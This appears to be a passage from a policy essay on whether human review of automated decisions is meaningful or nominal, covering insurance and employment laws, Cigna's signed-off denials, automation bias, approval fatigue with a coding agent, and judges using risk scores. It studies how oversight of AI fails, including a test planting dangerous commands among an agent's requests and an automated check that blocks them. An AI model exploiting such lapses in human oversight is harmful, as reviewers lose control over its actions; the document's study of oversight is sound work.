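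An employer that relies primarily on the system must also tell the fired worker in writing that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. If people respond to being told a human was involved as they did in Waldman and Martin's scenarios, the notice may make the worker less likely to question the review, even if it took only a few seconds.

### Tasks reserved for humans

Texas went further in 2025 with SB 815, a health insurance bill. As the legislature passed it, the bill bars a company that reviews claims from using an automated system "to make, wholly or partly," a decision that care isn't medically necessary. The state's insurance commissioner may at any time inspect how the company uses such systems. The ban doesn't cover approvals, so an insurer can let software approve care without human review.

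The drafting history makes it less certain that the law is an outright ban on algorithms in denials, as Khan reads it. An earlier version, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815*, barred insurers from using a system to "suggest, recommend, generate, provide, make, or assist in making" a denial. The enacted ban keeps only "make". An insurer could argue that legislators deliberately allowed software to recommend a denial that a doctor then makes. A patient could reply that a doctor who follows such a recommendation has let the software make part of the decision, and that the law defines automated systems to include those that only recommend. The law also exempts "administrative support", which might cover software that sorts claims into those a doctor will see and those the insurer pays at once.

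An Illinois nursing bill has a similar weak point. Khan cites the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3702* (2026) as an example of reserved tasks. Under *HB4804*, the House bill with the same synopsis, AI may not carry out nursing assessments, make diagnoses or write care plans. But it may determine whom to admit, discharge or transfer if a nurse reviews and approves the result, so the task reserved for the nurse in these decisions is review.

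The bill is more specific about the review than most. The nurse must document why she accepted or rejected the output, and her employer must give her access to the data and key factors behind it. The bill exempts claims processing that doesn't displace a nurse's clinical judgement. The Senate bill went back to the Assignments Committee in May without passing, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026).

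### One denial under each wording

Suppose a patient is recovering from a hip replacement, and her doctor asks the insurer to pay for two more weeks in a rehabilitation centre. The insurer's software compares her with similar patients, most of whom were home by this stage, and recommends a denial. A physiotherapist noted in her file that she lives alone on the third floor of a building without a lift, but the software didn't use the note. A doctor at the insurer now has to decide whether to follow the recommendation.

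Only the Texas law and the Right to Override bill cover insurers. The table's entry for each of the others is based on a hypothetical insurance law with the same wording.

| Wording | What the insurer's doctor would have to do | Could she deny the claim without reading the note? |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, as enacted | Make the decision | Yes |
| Virginia, as introduced | Review the recommendation and record why she accepts it | Yes, if she could give reasons without it |
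| Right to Override bill | Use her own judgement, with protection if she refuses | Yes, though a regulator could fault an employer that let this become routine |
| California, in June 2026 | Investigate independently | Probably not |
| California, as signed | Check the recommendation against the software's data or other information | Yes, if the software's data supported the denial |
| Texas, as enacted | Reach the denial herself | Perhaps, but she couldn't let the software decide for her |

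Only a requirement to investigate independently comes close to ensuring that the reviewer finds the note, and California dropped that requirement. The Right to Override bill would help most if she had already found the note and feared the consequences of acting on it. The Texas wording could stop the insurer from relying on the software but still allow her to be careless. A good insurance law would probably combine the federal bill's protection, California's June wording and Texas's inspections.

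### Europe's "solely"

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company relying on consent or a contract must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for health data.

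Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to add a token human. An insurer that lets its software refuse a patient's rehabilitation stay must fit one of the article's exceptions and, in most cases, offer her a human review. If a doctor signs each refusal, the insurer can claim that Article 22 doesn't apply. The patient would then lose her right to that review, which might have been the only time a human really considered her case.

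European data protection authorities wrote in joint guidelines, revised in 2018, that a company can't escape Article 22 of the GDPR through token human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. But courts don't have to follow the guidelines, and a regulator still has to find out what the reviewer did.

The EU Court of Justice also narrowed the loophole in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, which treated a credit score as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a woman in Germany a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave her only general information, treating the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision, not SCHUFA. The German court that referred the case noted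 that the lender almost always refused a loan when the score was poor.

The judges reasoned that the law would have a gap if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The applicant would have had no way to find out how the score was calculated, because the lender didn't know and SCHUFA, which did, could say that it hadn't decided anything. After the ruling, a bank clerk's sign-off on the score no longer exempts the company that produced it from the law.

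Under the ruling, whether the law applies depends on how much people rely on the machine in practice. That is the right test for a nominal checkpoint, but reliance is hard to prove from outside. The Court also didn't say how much work a reviewer must do for her decision to count as her own. SCHUFA would be a close precedent if our patient's insurer had bought its recommendation from another company and nearly always followed it, but a less direct one if the insurer had built the software itself.

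### Meaningful involvement in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten this part of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. Refusals that a doctor signs in batches should count as solely automated under this test. Under the EU text, a lawyer has to rely on guidelines and case law to reach the same result.

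However, the Act relaxed the rules for solely automated decisions. Companies can now make most significant decisions without a human if they tell people, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. The old restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. They would still protect the rehabilitation patient, but a British employer could use software to reject job applicants and involve a person only when an applicant asks. Bambauer and Risch's results suggest that fewer applicants would ask for a person than want one.

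The Act therefore removes much of the incentive to add a token human reviewer, partly by letting companies make decisions without one. This is more honest than token review, but it may be worse for anyone hoping the law will keep people in the process by default.

### Oversight by design

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems as well as the decisions made with them. Article 14 requires developers of "high-risk" AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Article 26 requires organisations using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training,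 authority and support.

Of the five conditions for a meaningful checkpoint, the two articles cover information, skill and authority fairly well. They address time only through the vague word "support", and neither protects an overseer whose employer dislikes her refusals. The rules also assume that people can oversee such systems well once they have the means, which the scholar Ben Green disputes.

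Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on a list of uses. The list includes hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, and health insurance pricing, but it doesn't mention a private insurer's decisions on individual claims, so Article 14 might not help our patient.

Nobody knows yet how regulators will enforce it. The duties for the listed uses were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, in force since July, postponed them to December 2, 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in products that EU safety rules already cover to August 2, 2028. Companies that buy hiring or credit software before December 2027 can set up their review procedures without having to meet these duties, and may be reluctant to rebuild them afterwards.

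### Few findings of sham review

Courts and regulators have rarely found that a human review was a sham. The clearest finding came from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in April 2023, in a case brought by Uber drivers from Britain and Portugal. Uber had deactivated their accounts after its software flagged signs of fraud. It said members of a specialist risk team had examined the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The appeal court did not, because Uber hadn't shown what qualifications or knowledge these employees had, and the drivers had no chance to speak to them. It concluded that the human involvement was little more than symbolic and that the decisions fell under Article 22. Uber had to give the drivers information about how it had made those decisions.

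Other enforcement has mostly concerned fully automated decisions. In 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 after its software rejected credit card applications from people with good credit records and the company failed to explain why. That case was easier to prove because the company didn't claim that anyone had reviewed the applications. In the United States, the lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth may produce findings about nominal review, but neither has yet.

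Sham review may be more common than the few findings suggest, since the records of how long a reviewer spent and what she opened stay with the company. The Amsterdam drivers won largely because the court expected Uber to show what its staff had done, and Uber couldn't. California's law puts a similar burden on employers, and Texas lets its commissioner inspect an insurer without waiting for a complaint. Written reasons for each decision would give outsiders something to examine, but Virginia's legislators removed that requirement from their bill.

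## How competition and habit empty a human checkpoint

Human review is what economists call a *credence good*, one whose quality the buyer can't judge even after receiving it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the idea in 1973 with the example of an operation to remove an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased. Similarly, a patient whose insurer refuses a claim sees only the letter and may not know enough medicine to judge the refusal.

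A company that pays people to properly review an AI's decisions earns no more trust than one that pays them only to sign off, unless somebody exposes the difference. Real review also costs more, so a rival that skips it can charge less while still promising human review. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares such promises to greenwashing, because the phrase "human in the loop" makes a system sound safe without telling anyone what the human does. The law can reward the phrase too. A proposed EU directive on AI liability, which the EU later withdrew, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role.

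In *hollowing out*, a meaningful human checkpoint becomes nominal while its form stays the same. Cost can cause this, and so can habit, even when the reviewer's employer wants her to be careful.

### When a signature is cheaper

Nominal review pays when

(cost of a real review − cost of a nominal review) × cases per year > yearly chance of detection × penalty

The penalty includes damages and lost customers as well as fines. In an example with invented numbers, an insurer decides 10,000 claims on each of 250 working days, or 2.5 million a year, and pays its reviewers $60 an hour.

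| | Ten-minute review | Six-second review |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per case | $10 | $0.10 |
| Cost per year | $25 million | $250,000 |
| Reviewers needed, at eight hours a day | 209 | 3 |

The insurer saves $24.75 million a year by choosing the six-second review. If the chance of detection is 5% a year, the penalty would have to exceed $495 million before real review became cheaper.

That comes to $198 for each case. A fine of $500 per case, the amount in California's new law on firing decisions, is larger but may still not be enough, because a regulator would have to prove each violation. If she proved 1,000, the fines would total $500,000, which the insurer saves in about five working days.

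The formula leaves out what the software's mistakes cost the company. Suppose the software errs in 2% of cases and real reviewers catch half of those errors. They would catch 25,000 errors a year, and real review would pay for itself if each one cost the insurer more than $990. A bank loses money when it lends to someone who can't repay, so it has a reason to check its software's approvals. An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim keeps the money, so catching that mistake adds to the cost of review. Companies are therefore least likely to pay for real review when someone else bears the loss from their mistakes, and those are often the cases where people most want a human to look.

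### What Cigna saved

Cigna's PXDX system shows these incentives at work. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary medical denial, screened by a nurse and then reviewed by a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Cigna had therefore found it cheaper to pay many small claims than to question them. Under PXDX, doctors no longer opened the files, which made these claims worth denying. One former Cigna doctor said signing fifty denials took about ten seconds.

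The doctors spent about 100 hours on 300,000 denials over two months, an average of 1.2 seconds each. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken 50,000 hours, enough to occupy roughly 150 doctors full time for those two months. Alan Muney, whose team built the system, said that reviewing each one by hand would have meant hiring many more doctors.

In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PXDX list. Until then it had paid every claim for the test without looking at the file. Its officials estimated that listing the test would let the company refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Cigna added the test even though the officials acknowledged that refusals would "create a negative customer experience".

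If an ordinary denial cost Cigna a few hundred dollars, having a doctor review each of these claims carefully would have cost more than it saved. Cigna's realistic alternative to a nominal checkpoint was to keep paying the claims. A rule that made a doctor actually read every file would have protected these patients mainly by making denials too expensive. A human-in-the-loop mandate can therefore slow automation even if the human never catches an error, but only while review stays expensive, and that expense gives the company a reason to make review cheap.

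Muney argued that everyone gains when insurers refuse unnecessary care and costs fall, which may be true of some tests on the list. The doctors' signatures added nothing to those savings. An openly automatic refusal with an easy appeal could have saved the same money without telling patients that a doctor had judged their case.

The chance of detection was also low. Cigna expected few appeals, and an appeal went first to another of its own doctors. Some executives had asked whether such fast denials were legal, and the company's lawyers approved them. The system ran for more than a decade before ProPublica described it. By then, insurance executives said, similar systems existed elsewhere in the industry, and Muney said his group had built one at UnitedHealthcare before he joined Cigna. Competition could explain this pattern, but so could executives taking their ideas with them when they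 change jobs.

### Polish job centres

Public agencies have no competitors, but they can be understaffed. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that advised caseworkers on sorting unemployed people into three groups, each entitled to different help. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) describes an underfunded service that had offered an active employment programme to fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people in 2011.

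The algorithm scored people on 24 pieces of information from their registration and an interview. The clerk was supposed to treat the result as advice and make the final decision. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that many clerks instead let the computer decide. Others used the score as part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted it to suit what the unemployed person wanted. The rules also made it difficult to change someone's assigned group, so clerks who disagreed with the algorithm lacked some of the authority a meaningful checkpoint needs.

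Clerks who deferred to the algorithm didn't necessarily trust it. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that 44% of local job centres told the government that profiling was useless in their daily work. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third group, which reduced their chances of getting help. The government withdrew the system after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it on procedural grounds concerning data protection, not over how often clerks overruled the computer.

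### How attention and skill fade

Even a reviewer with enough time can drift into approving whatever the machine suggests. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this automation bias with simulated criminal cases. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and judged how likely each was to be guilty. A fictitious AI also gave an assessment, which fitted the witness statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Half the participants saw the AI's assessment before judging, and the other half saw it afterwards.

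Across this experiment and a follow-up, wrong assessments made people's judgements less accurate, particularly when people saw the assessment before making their own, as they do with most real systems. The researchers modelled their experiment on RisCanvi, which Catalan prison officials use to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. The officials reportedly disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend.

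Those two figures don't show that officials approve the system's mistakes. A high-risk prisoner may not reoffend, and much of the agreement may concern prisoners whom RisCanvi correctly rates as low-risk. But the system doesn't display its 18% record, so officials probably don't know how much weight to give a high rating.

Over a longer period, reviewers also lose skill. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over routine work, its operators get less practice and know less about what is going on at any moment, yet they have to step in when it fails, typically in an unusual and difficult case. The pilots of Air France flight 447 were in this position when their autopilot disconnected.

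In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own. An agent can produce plans and actions faster than a person can read them, so reviewers rely on shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, may treat an agent's stated plan as a reliable account of what it will do. The researchers also warn of a possible feedback loop, which they haven't measured. A tired reviewer may approve work because it looks confident and is easy to skim, and if a developer trains the agent on those approvals, the agent may produce more work of that kind.

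They also consider the objection that people will adapt, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions while it is still working. That seems right about the difficulty of the task, but it is less convincing as a prediction that people won't adapt, since much of their evidence on lasting skill loss is recent or self-reported.

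Better AI may make human reviewers less attentive. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications and gave some of them AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI.

A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each file checks 48 files in an eight-hour day. She finds about five errors a day if the machine errs once in ten files, but only about one a month if it errs once in a thousand. In the second case, her care makes no difference to any result on all the other days. At $10 a file, a reviewer who catches every error costs her employer $100 per error at the higher error rate and $10,000 at the lower one. An employer might reasonably drop the reviewer if the errors concern $350 blood tests, but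 not if one error could ruin somebody's life.

### Approving what a coding agent does

Coding agents, which are AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's computer, offer unusually good data on human review because they record every approval. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

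Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests to run commands. That alone doesn't show carelessness, since most commands are probably harmless. So the company had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

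Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was testing its own replacement for the requests, an automated check called auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Real users may be more careful than the testers, who were working in an artificial environment and had no project of their own to lose. But the commands were obviously dangerous, and subtler ones would probably get past even more people.

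In the same study, auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused 6 of those. If a person as alert as these testers had reviewed everything that auto mode allowed, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

By contrast, Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them for whole tasks. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than errors in the plans, but people evidently don't approve everything an AI proposes. They seem to engage more with a few substantial questions than with dozens of small ones, which is why Mitchell and colleagues suggest grouping related actions and saving people's attention for the decisions that need it.

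Anthropic mostly stopped asking for people's attention instead of trying to restore it. From August 14, 2026, new sessions on several of its plans ran in auto mode unless the user had chosen otherwise. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the automated check has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The change may well have made users safer, but it also shows that a checkpoint can fail in two stages. People first stop paying attention, and then the evidence of their inattention becomes the case for removing them.

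### Code review under a target

Companies also have programmers review each other's work, and a colleague normally reads each proposed code change before it goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of changes each engineer completed within a year. The company reached the target in April 2026, and by then about 90% of changes carried its label for AI-written work.

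The number of proposed changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that a human commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, while humans still approved about half of all changes without comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The share of changes covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%.

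The company's reviewers did more reviewing in total but couldn't keep up, and the company measured success by the number of completed changes, not by how carefully anyone had read them. This is a milder failure of human review than Cigna's, and it may be more common because nobody has to decide to weaken review.

But the thinner review didn't visibly harm the software. Developers still merged most proposed changes, though the rate fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. Reviewers didn't give AI-written changes less attention than others, either. After the target was announced, those changes drew about 9% more human comments than the same author's other changes of similar size, and they took about 20% longer to merge once a human started reviewing them.

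Perhaps much of the old review was unnecessary, or the automated reviewers did the job just as well. He and colleagues take the steady rates as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that the rates don't capture unnoticed defects, service failures or code that has become harder to maintain. A high merge rate is also weak evidence of quality when the reviewers who decide what to merge have become more lenient. Review also teaches programmers how their colleagues' code works, so they learn less when there is less of it. A company can go without that knowledge for months before it needs someone who understands the system well enough to repair it.

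Studies of open-source projects disagree on whether AI-written changes get less attention. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged changes that people made with AI had no review or comment from anyone but their author. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), changes from four of the five agents studied drew more comments on average than human-written ones, although changes from all five merged faster.

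*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) may explain part of the disagreement. In repositories for AI research and development, humans reviewed AI-written changes less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the data by contributor removed that gap, so it probably had more to do with who submitted the changes than with the AI. Human comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of change, and comments on changes with no detectable AI use fell to the level of AI-written ones. Comparing the two kinds of change at a single point in time would miss a decline that affects both.

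### When reviewers are right to agree

A good machine also produces a low override rate, so an employer who responded to a low rate by telling reviewers to disagree more could make decisions worse. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Where the AI was more accurate than the people, combining them reduced performance.

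Some professionals don't defer to the machine. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two equally accurate models that predicted each applicant's chance of admission on a ten-step scale, and randomly chose which model's score the admissions officer saw. The models disagreed about more than 70% of applicants. Applicants weren't meaningfully more likely to be admitted when the officer saw the more favourable score, even where the models disagreed widely.

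These officers evidently made their own decisions. They read essays and recommendation letters, had to put together a whole class, and used the score mainly to decide which files to read early. They had no recommendation to confirm. The result doesn't show that their decisions were good, and they may have ignored the score. But it suggests that people resist automation bias better when their job already requires them to form their own view.

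Lee and colleagues also describe a study in which child-welfare hotline workers were less likely to follow an algorithm when the score on their screen misstated the risk, even though overriding the algorithm required a supervisor's approval. Sele and Chugunova's participants did the opposite, perhaps because they had no information beyond what the model used, whereas the hotline workers could draw on information beyond the score.

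### Testing a checkpoint

A reviewer may agree with a machine because it is good or because she is inattentive, and telling which requires looking at what she does when the machine is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues propose several measurements, which the table lists along with ways each could mislead.

| What to measure | Sign of a nominal checkpoint | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Too short to read the file, or no longer for harder cases | A reviewer can leave a file open without reading it |
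| Requests for more information | Few, even when the stakes are high | The files may already be complete |
| Override rate over time | It falls as the reviewer tires or cases get harder | The machine may have improved |
| Overrides when the machine is wrong | No more frequent than when it is right | People discover only some errors, for example through appeals |
| Planted errors | The reviewer misses most of them | Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones |

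A very short time per case shows that a review was nominal, but a longer time is weaker evidence that the review was real, because a doctor who spends ten minutes on a case may have been on the phone.

Planted errors, such as Anthropic's dangerous command, are the most direct test, but judging a single reviewer with them is slow. If one file in a hundred contains a planted error, a reviewer who handles 48 files a day will see 20 planted errors in about two months. Even if she catches all 20, she could still be missing as many as one error in seven, at 95% confidence.

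Testing a whole company is much easier. A regulator who slipped 1,000 flawed files into the imaginary insurer's queue would learn its reviewers' catch rate to within about three percentage points. At ten minutes a file, the reviewers' time would cost about $10,000. The regulator should write the files herself, since an insurer that wanted a good score could plant only obvious errors. She would also have to disguise them, or the insurer could review only the test files carefully and go on signing the rest.

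Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which managers could turn against the reviewers, and that people learn to satisfy whatever measure they face. Testing the company rather than the individual reduces the risk to reviewers. It also means a smaller penalty can deter the company. If the insurer knew that a regulator would test it every year and that six-second reviews would certainly fail, any penalty above $24.75 million would make real review cheaper. With a 5% chance of detection, the penalty had to exceed $495 million.

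## Judges who decide with algorithmic risk scores

In American criminal courts, outsiders can often compare the software's recommendation with the judge's decision, because records show both, along with whether the person later missed a hearing or was arrested again. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison between an insurer's software and its doctor. The legal requirement for a human decision-maker is also strongest in courts, so they provide the best measurements we have of a human checkpoint that exists partly to make decisions acceptable.

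### What goes into a score

A *risk score* is a statistical estimate, shown to a judge, of how likely a person is to reoffend or miss court. One widely used tool for bail hearings, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), calculates its scores from nine facts, such as the person's age, earlier convictions and earlier missed court dates, but not race or gender. The PSA gives a six-level score for missing court, another for committing a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime.

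A second formula turns these scores into a recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the recommendation is either cash bail or a "signature bond", which lets the person go without paying anything. The formula also reflects local policy, such as how much risk the county will tolerate, so two counties could make opposite recommendations for a person with the same scores.

Algorithmic risk scores predict offending better than chance, but not very well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a review of six bail tools. When comparing a random defendant who went on to offend with one who did not, the tools gave the first a higher score 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also note that most of these tools are simple weighted sums of a few facts and don't use machine learning. Judges' responses to them may be a poor guide to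 how judges would respond to a much better system.

### The condition in Loomis

The leading American ruling on these scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors had linked Loomis to a drive-by shooting, which he denied, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS, a commercial tool, rated him a high risk. The trial judge, Scott Horne, mentioned that rating when he refused probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he couldn't check the score because the tool's maker treated its method as a trade secret.

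In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, the justices upheld the sentence 7 to 0. They held that judges may consider a risk score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (ProPublica, 2016) reported that judges must explain what other factors support their decision, and that each score must carry warnings about the tool's limits. Abrahamson wrote in a concurring opinion that a judge who considers a score must set out a meaningful process of reasoning on the record.

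The Loomis ruling writes legitimacy demand into law by letting the machine advise as long as a judge decides. But a judge can easily satisfy that condition. Horne, the sentencing judge, said at a later hearing that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the justices accepted that he had independent reasons. He may well have been right, but a judge who had simply followed the score could say the same thing, and nobody can rerun the hearing without it. Equivant, which makes COMPAS, emphasised the permission more than the limits in its *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, telling readers that the state could continue to use the product.

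So the ruling can't tell us whether judges defer to the scores. For that we need studies of many judges and many cases.

### Kentucky: advice as cover

Kentucky's bail judges were already receiving risk predictions when a new law added recommendations in June 2011. The recommendations were against money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores, and there was no recommendation for those with high scores. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) compared the two groups of defendants before and after the change. Albright reasoned that judges who used the tool only for its predictions should not have changed their decisions, because the recommendations gave them no new information.

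Judges became 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to forgo money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. In the 2024 version of the paper, Albright put the relative increase at 50% for defendants near the cutoff, but Albright's current abstract gives 30–40%.

Albright's explanation is that judges take all the blame if someone they release on their own initiative commits a violent crime, but only some of it if the legislature's tool recommended release. According to The Intercept (2020), the reform also made the risk assessments mandatory, so some judges may instead have started paying attention to predictions they had ignored.

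Megan Stevenson, a law professor, found in a 2018 study of the Kentucky reform that release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that rise had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," she told The Intercept. Kentucky's judges relied less on the algorithm over time, the opposite of the usual worry that people who check a machine's decisions start out careful and come to defer to it.

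Judges also responded differently to the lenient recommendation. Black defendants gained less from it than white defendants with identical scores, mostly because judges with more Black defendants were less likely to follow it. By using their discretion, the judges together widened a racial gap among defendants with the same score that would not have widened if they had all followed the tool.

### Virginia: judges with other aims

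Virginia's courts have used risk scores in sentencing since the early 2000s, partly to divert low-risk, nonviolent offenders from jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders who scored just below the cutoff, and so were recommended for diversion, with offenders just above it. The two groups were otherwise nearly alike. Those recommended for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

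Judges therefore paid attention to the scores, but they diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion. The scores shifted some imprisonment from low scorers to high scorers without reducing the total. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges' use of the scores appeared to decline over time.

Age is a large part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gives them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Adopting the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the increase was 15 points, so judges were shielding young defendants from most of the tool's effect.

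A risk score measures only how likely a 19-year-old is to offend again. If a court's job also includes judging how much punishment he deserves, it would be wrong to count a judge's departures from the score as mistakes. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier researchers overestimated judges' errors because they assumed judges were only trying to predict crime.

Judges also used their discretion in ways that are harder to defend. They were more lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores, and racial disparities grew in the courts where the tool had the most influence. The version that Stevenson and Doleac published in 2024 concludes that if judges had strictly followed the tool, there would have been less incarceration overall but longer sentences for young defendants. Whether the judges did better than the tool depends on how one weighs less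 incarceration against longer sentences for the young.

### When overriding adds mistakes

Bail decisions involve less moral judgement about what someone deserves, because the judge is mainly predicting what a defendant will do if released. This makes bail a better place to look for errors, but researchers still face the *selective labels problem*: they can see only what released defendants do, not what jailed defendants would have done. The two groups may also differ in ways that no record shows, since a judge may have seen something in the courtroom.

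Cases reach judges more or less at random, and Angelova, Dobbie and Yang used this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* to compare what happened when judges overrode a bail algorithm with what would have happened under the algorithm. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

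The better group is only about six of the 62 judges in the sample, but their behaviour makes sense. They were less likely to release defendants with violent charges or aggravating circumstances, which were related to risk. The weaker judges tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and overreacted more to striking events.

A judge who overrides a risk tool at random can add more mistakes than she corrects. Suppose a tool gives the wrong recommendation for 300 of 1,000 defendants, and a judge overrides 200 recommendations at random. She would correct about 60 mistakes and create about 140 new ones, raising the total from 300 to about 380. If all mistakes matter equally, overriding helps only when more than half of the overrides are correct.

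Such a judge fits neither of the categories used so far. Her checkpoint isn't nominal, because she changes one outcome in five, but it isn't meaningful either, because she lacks the skill to recognise an error. Her control over the decision makes it worse, yet she would still reassure someone who only wanted to know that a judge had decided.

Other work supports the idea that judges' predictions are often poor. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and others in which judges released defendants with a predicted crime risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a risk of 48%. In the study's simulation, an algorithm deciding alone could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, but in real courts judges still make the decisions.

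### The trial in Dane County

The best evidence on what a score adds comes from Dane County, where researchers ran what they describe as the first real-world field experiment of this kind. The judge received the PSA's scores and recommendation at randomly chosen bail hearings. At the others, the researchers calculated the recommendation but didn't show it to the judge. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed data on 1,891 cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

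| Judge's decision and PSA recommendation | PSA hidden from judge | PSA shown to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge more lenient than the PSA | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge harsher than the PSA | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without seeing it and in 75.5% after seeing it. Showing the recommendation increased agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, so most of the agreement was not deference. The overall use of cash bail barely changed, from 25.2% of cases to 25.6%.

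This comparison is close to an ideal test of a checkpoint because it shows what the human does without the machine's answer. An insurer's denial rate doesn't show that, and neither does the 3.2% rate at which Catalan prison officials disagree with the RisCanvi system. The officials might reach nearly the same ratings alone, but that seems unlikely because, as Agudo and colleagues explain, the system gives its rating first and then offers one button to confirm it and another to change it. A bail judge, by contrast, hears from a prosecutor and usually a defence lawyer, and must announce her own decision.

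Ben-Michael and colleagues also used the trial to compare decisions by the judge alone, the judge with the PSA, and the PSA alone. They counted a decision as a mistake if it released someone who then offended or missed court, or required cash from someone who would have done neither. The judge made mistakes at the same rate with and without the PSA. The PSA alone did worse than the judge on missed court dates and violent crime, mainly because it recommended cash bail for people who didn't need it. A large language model deciding alone also did worse.

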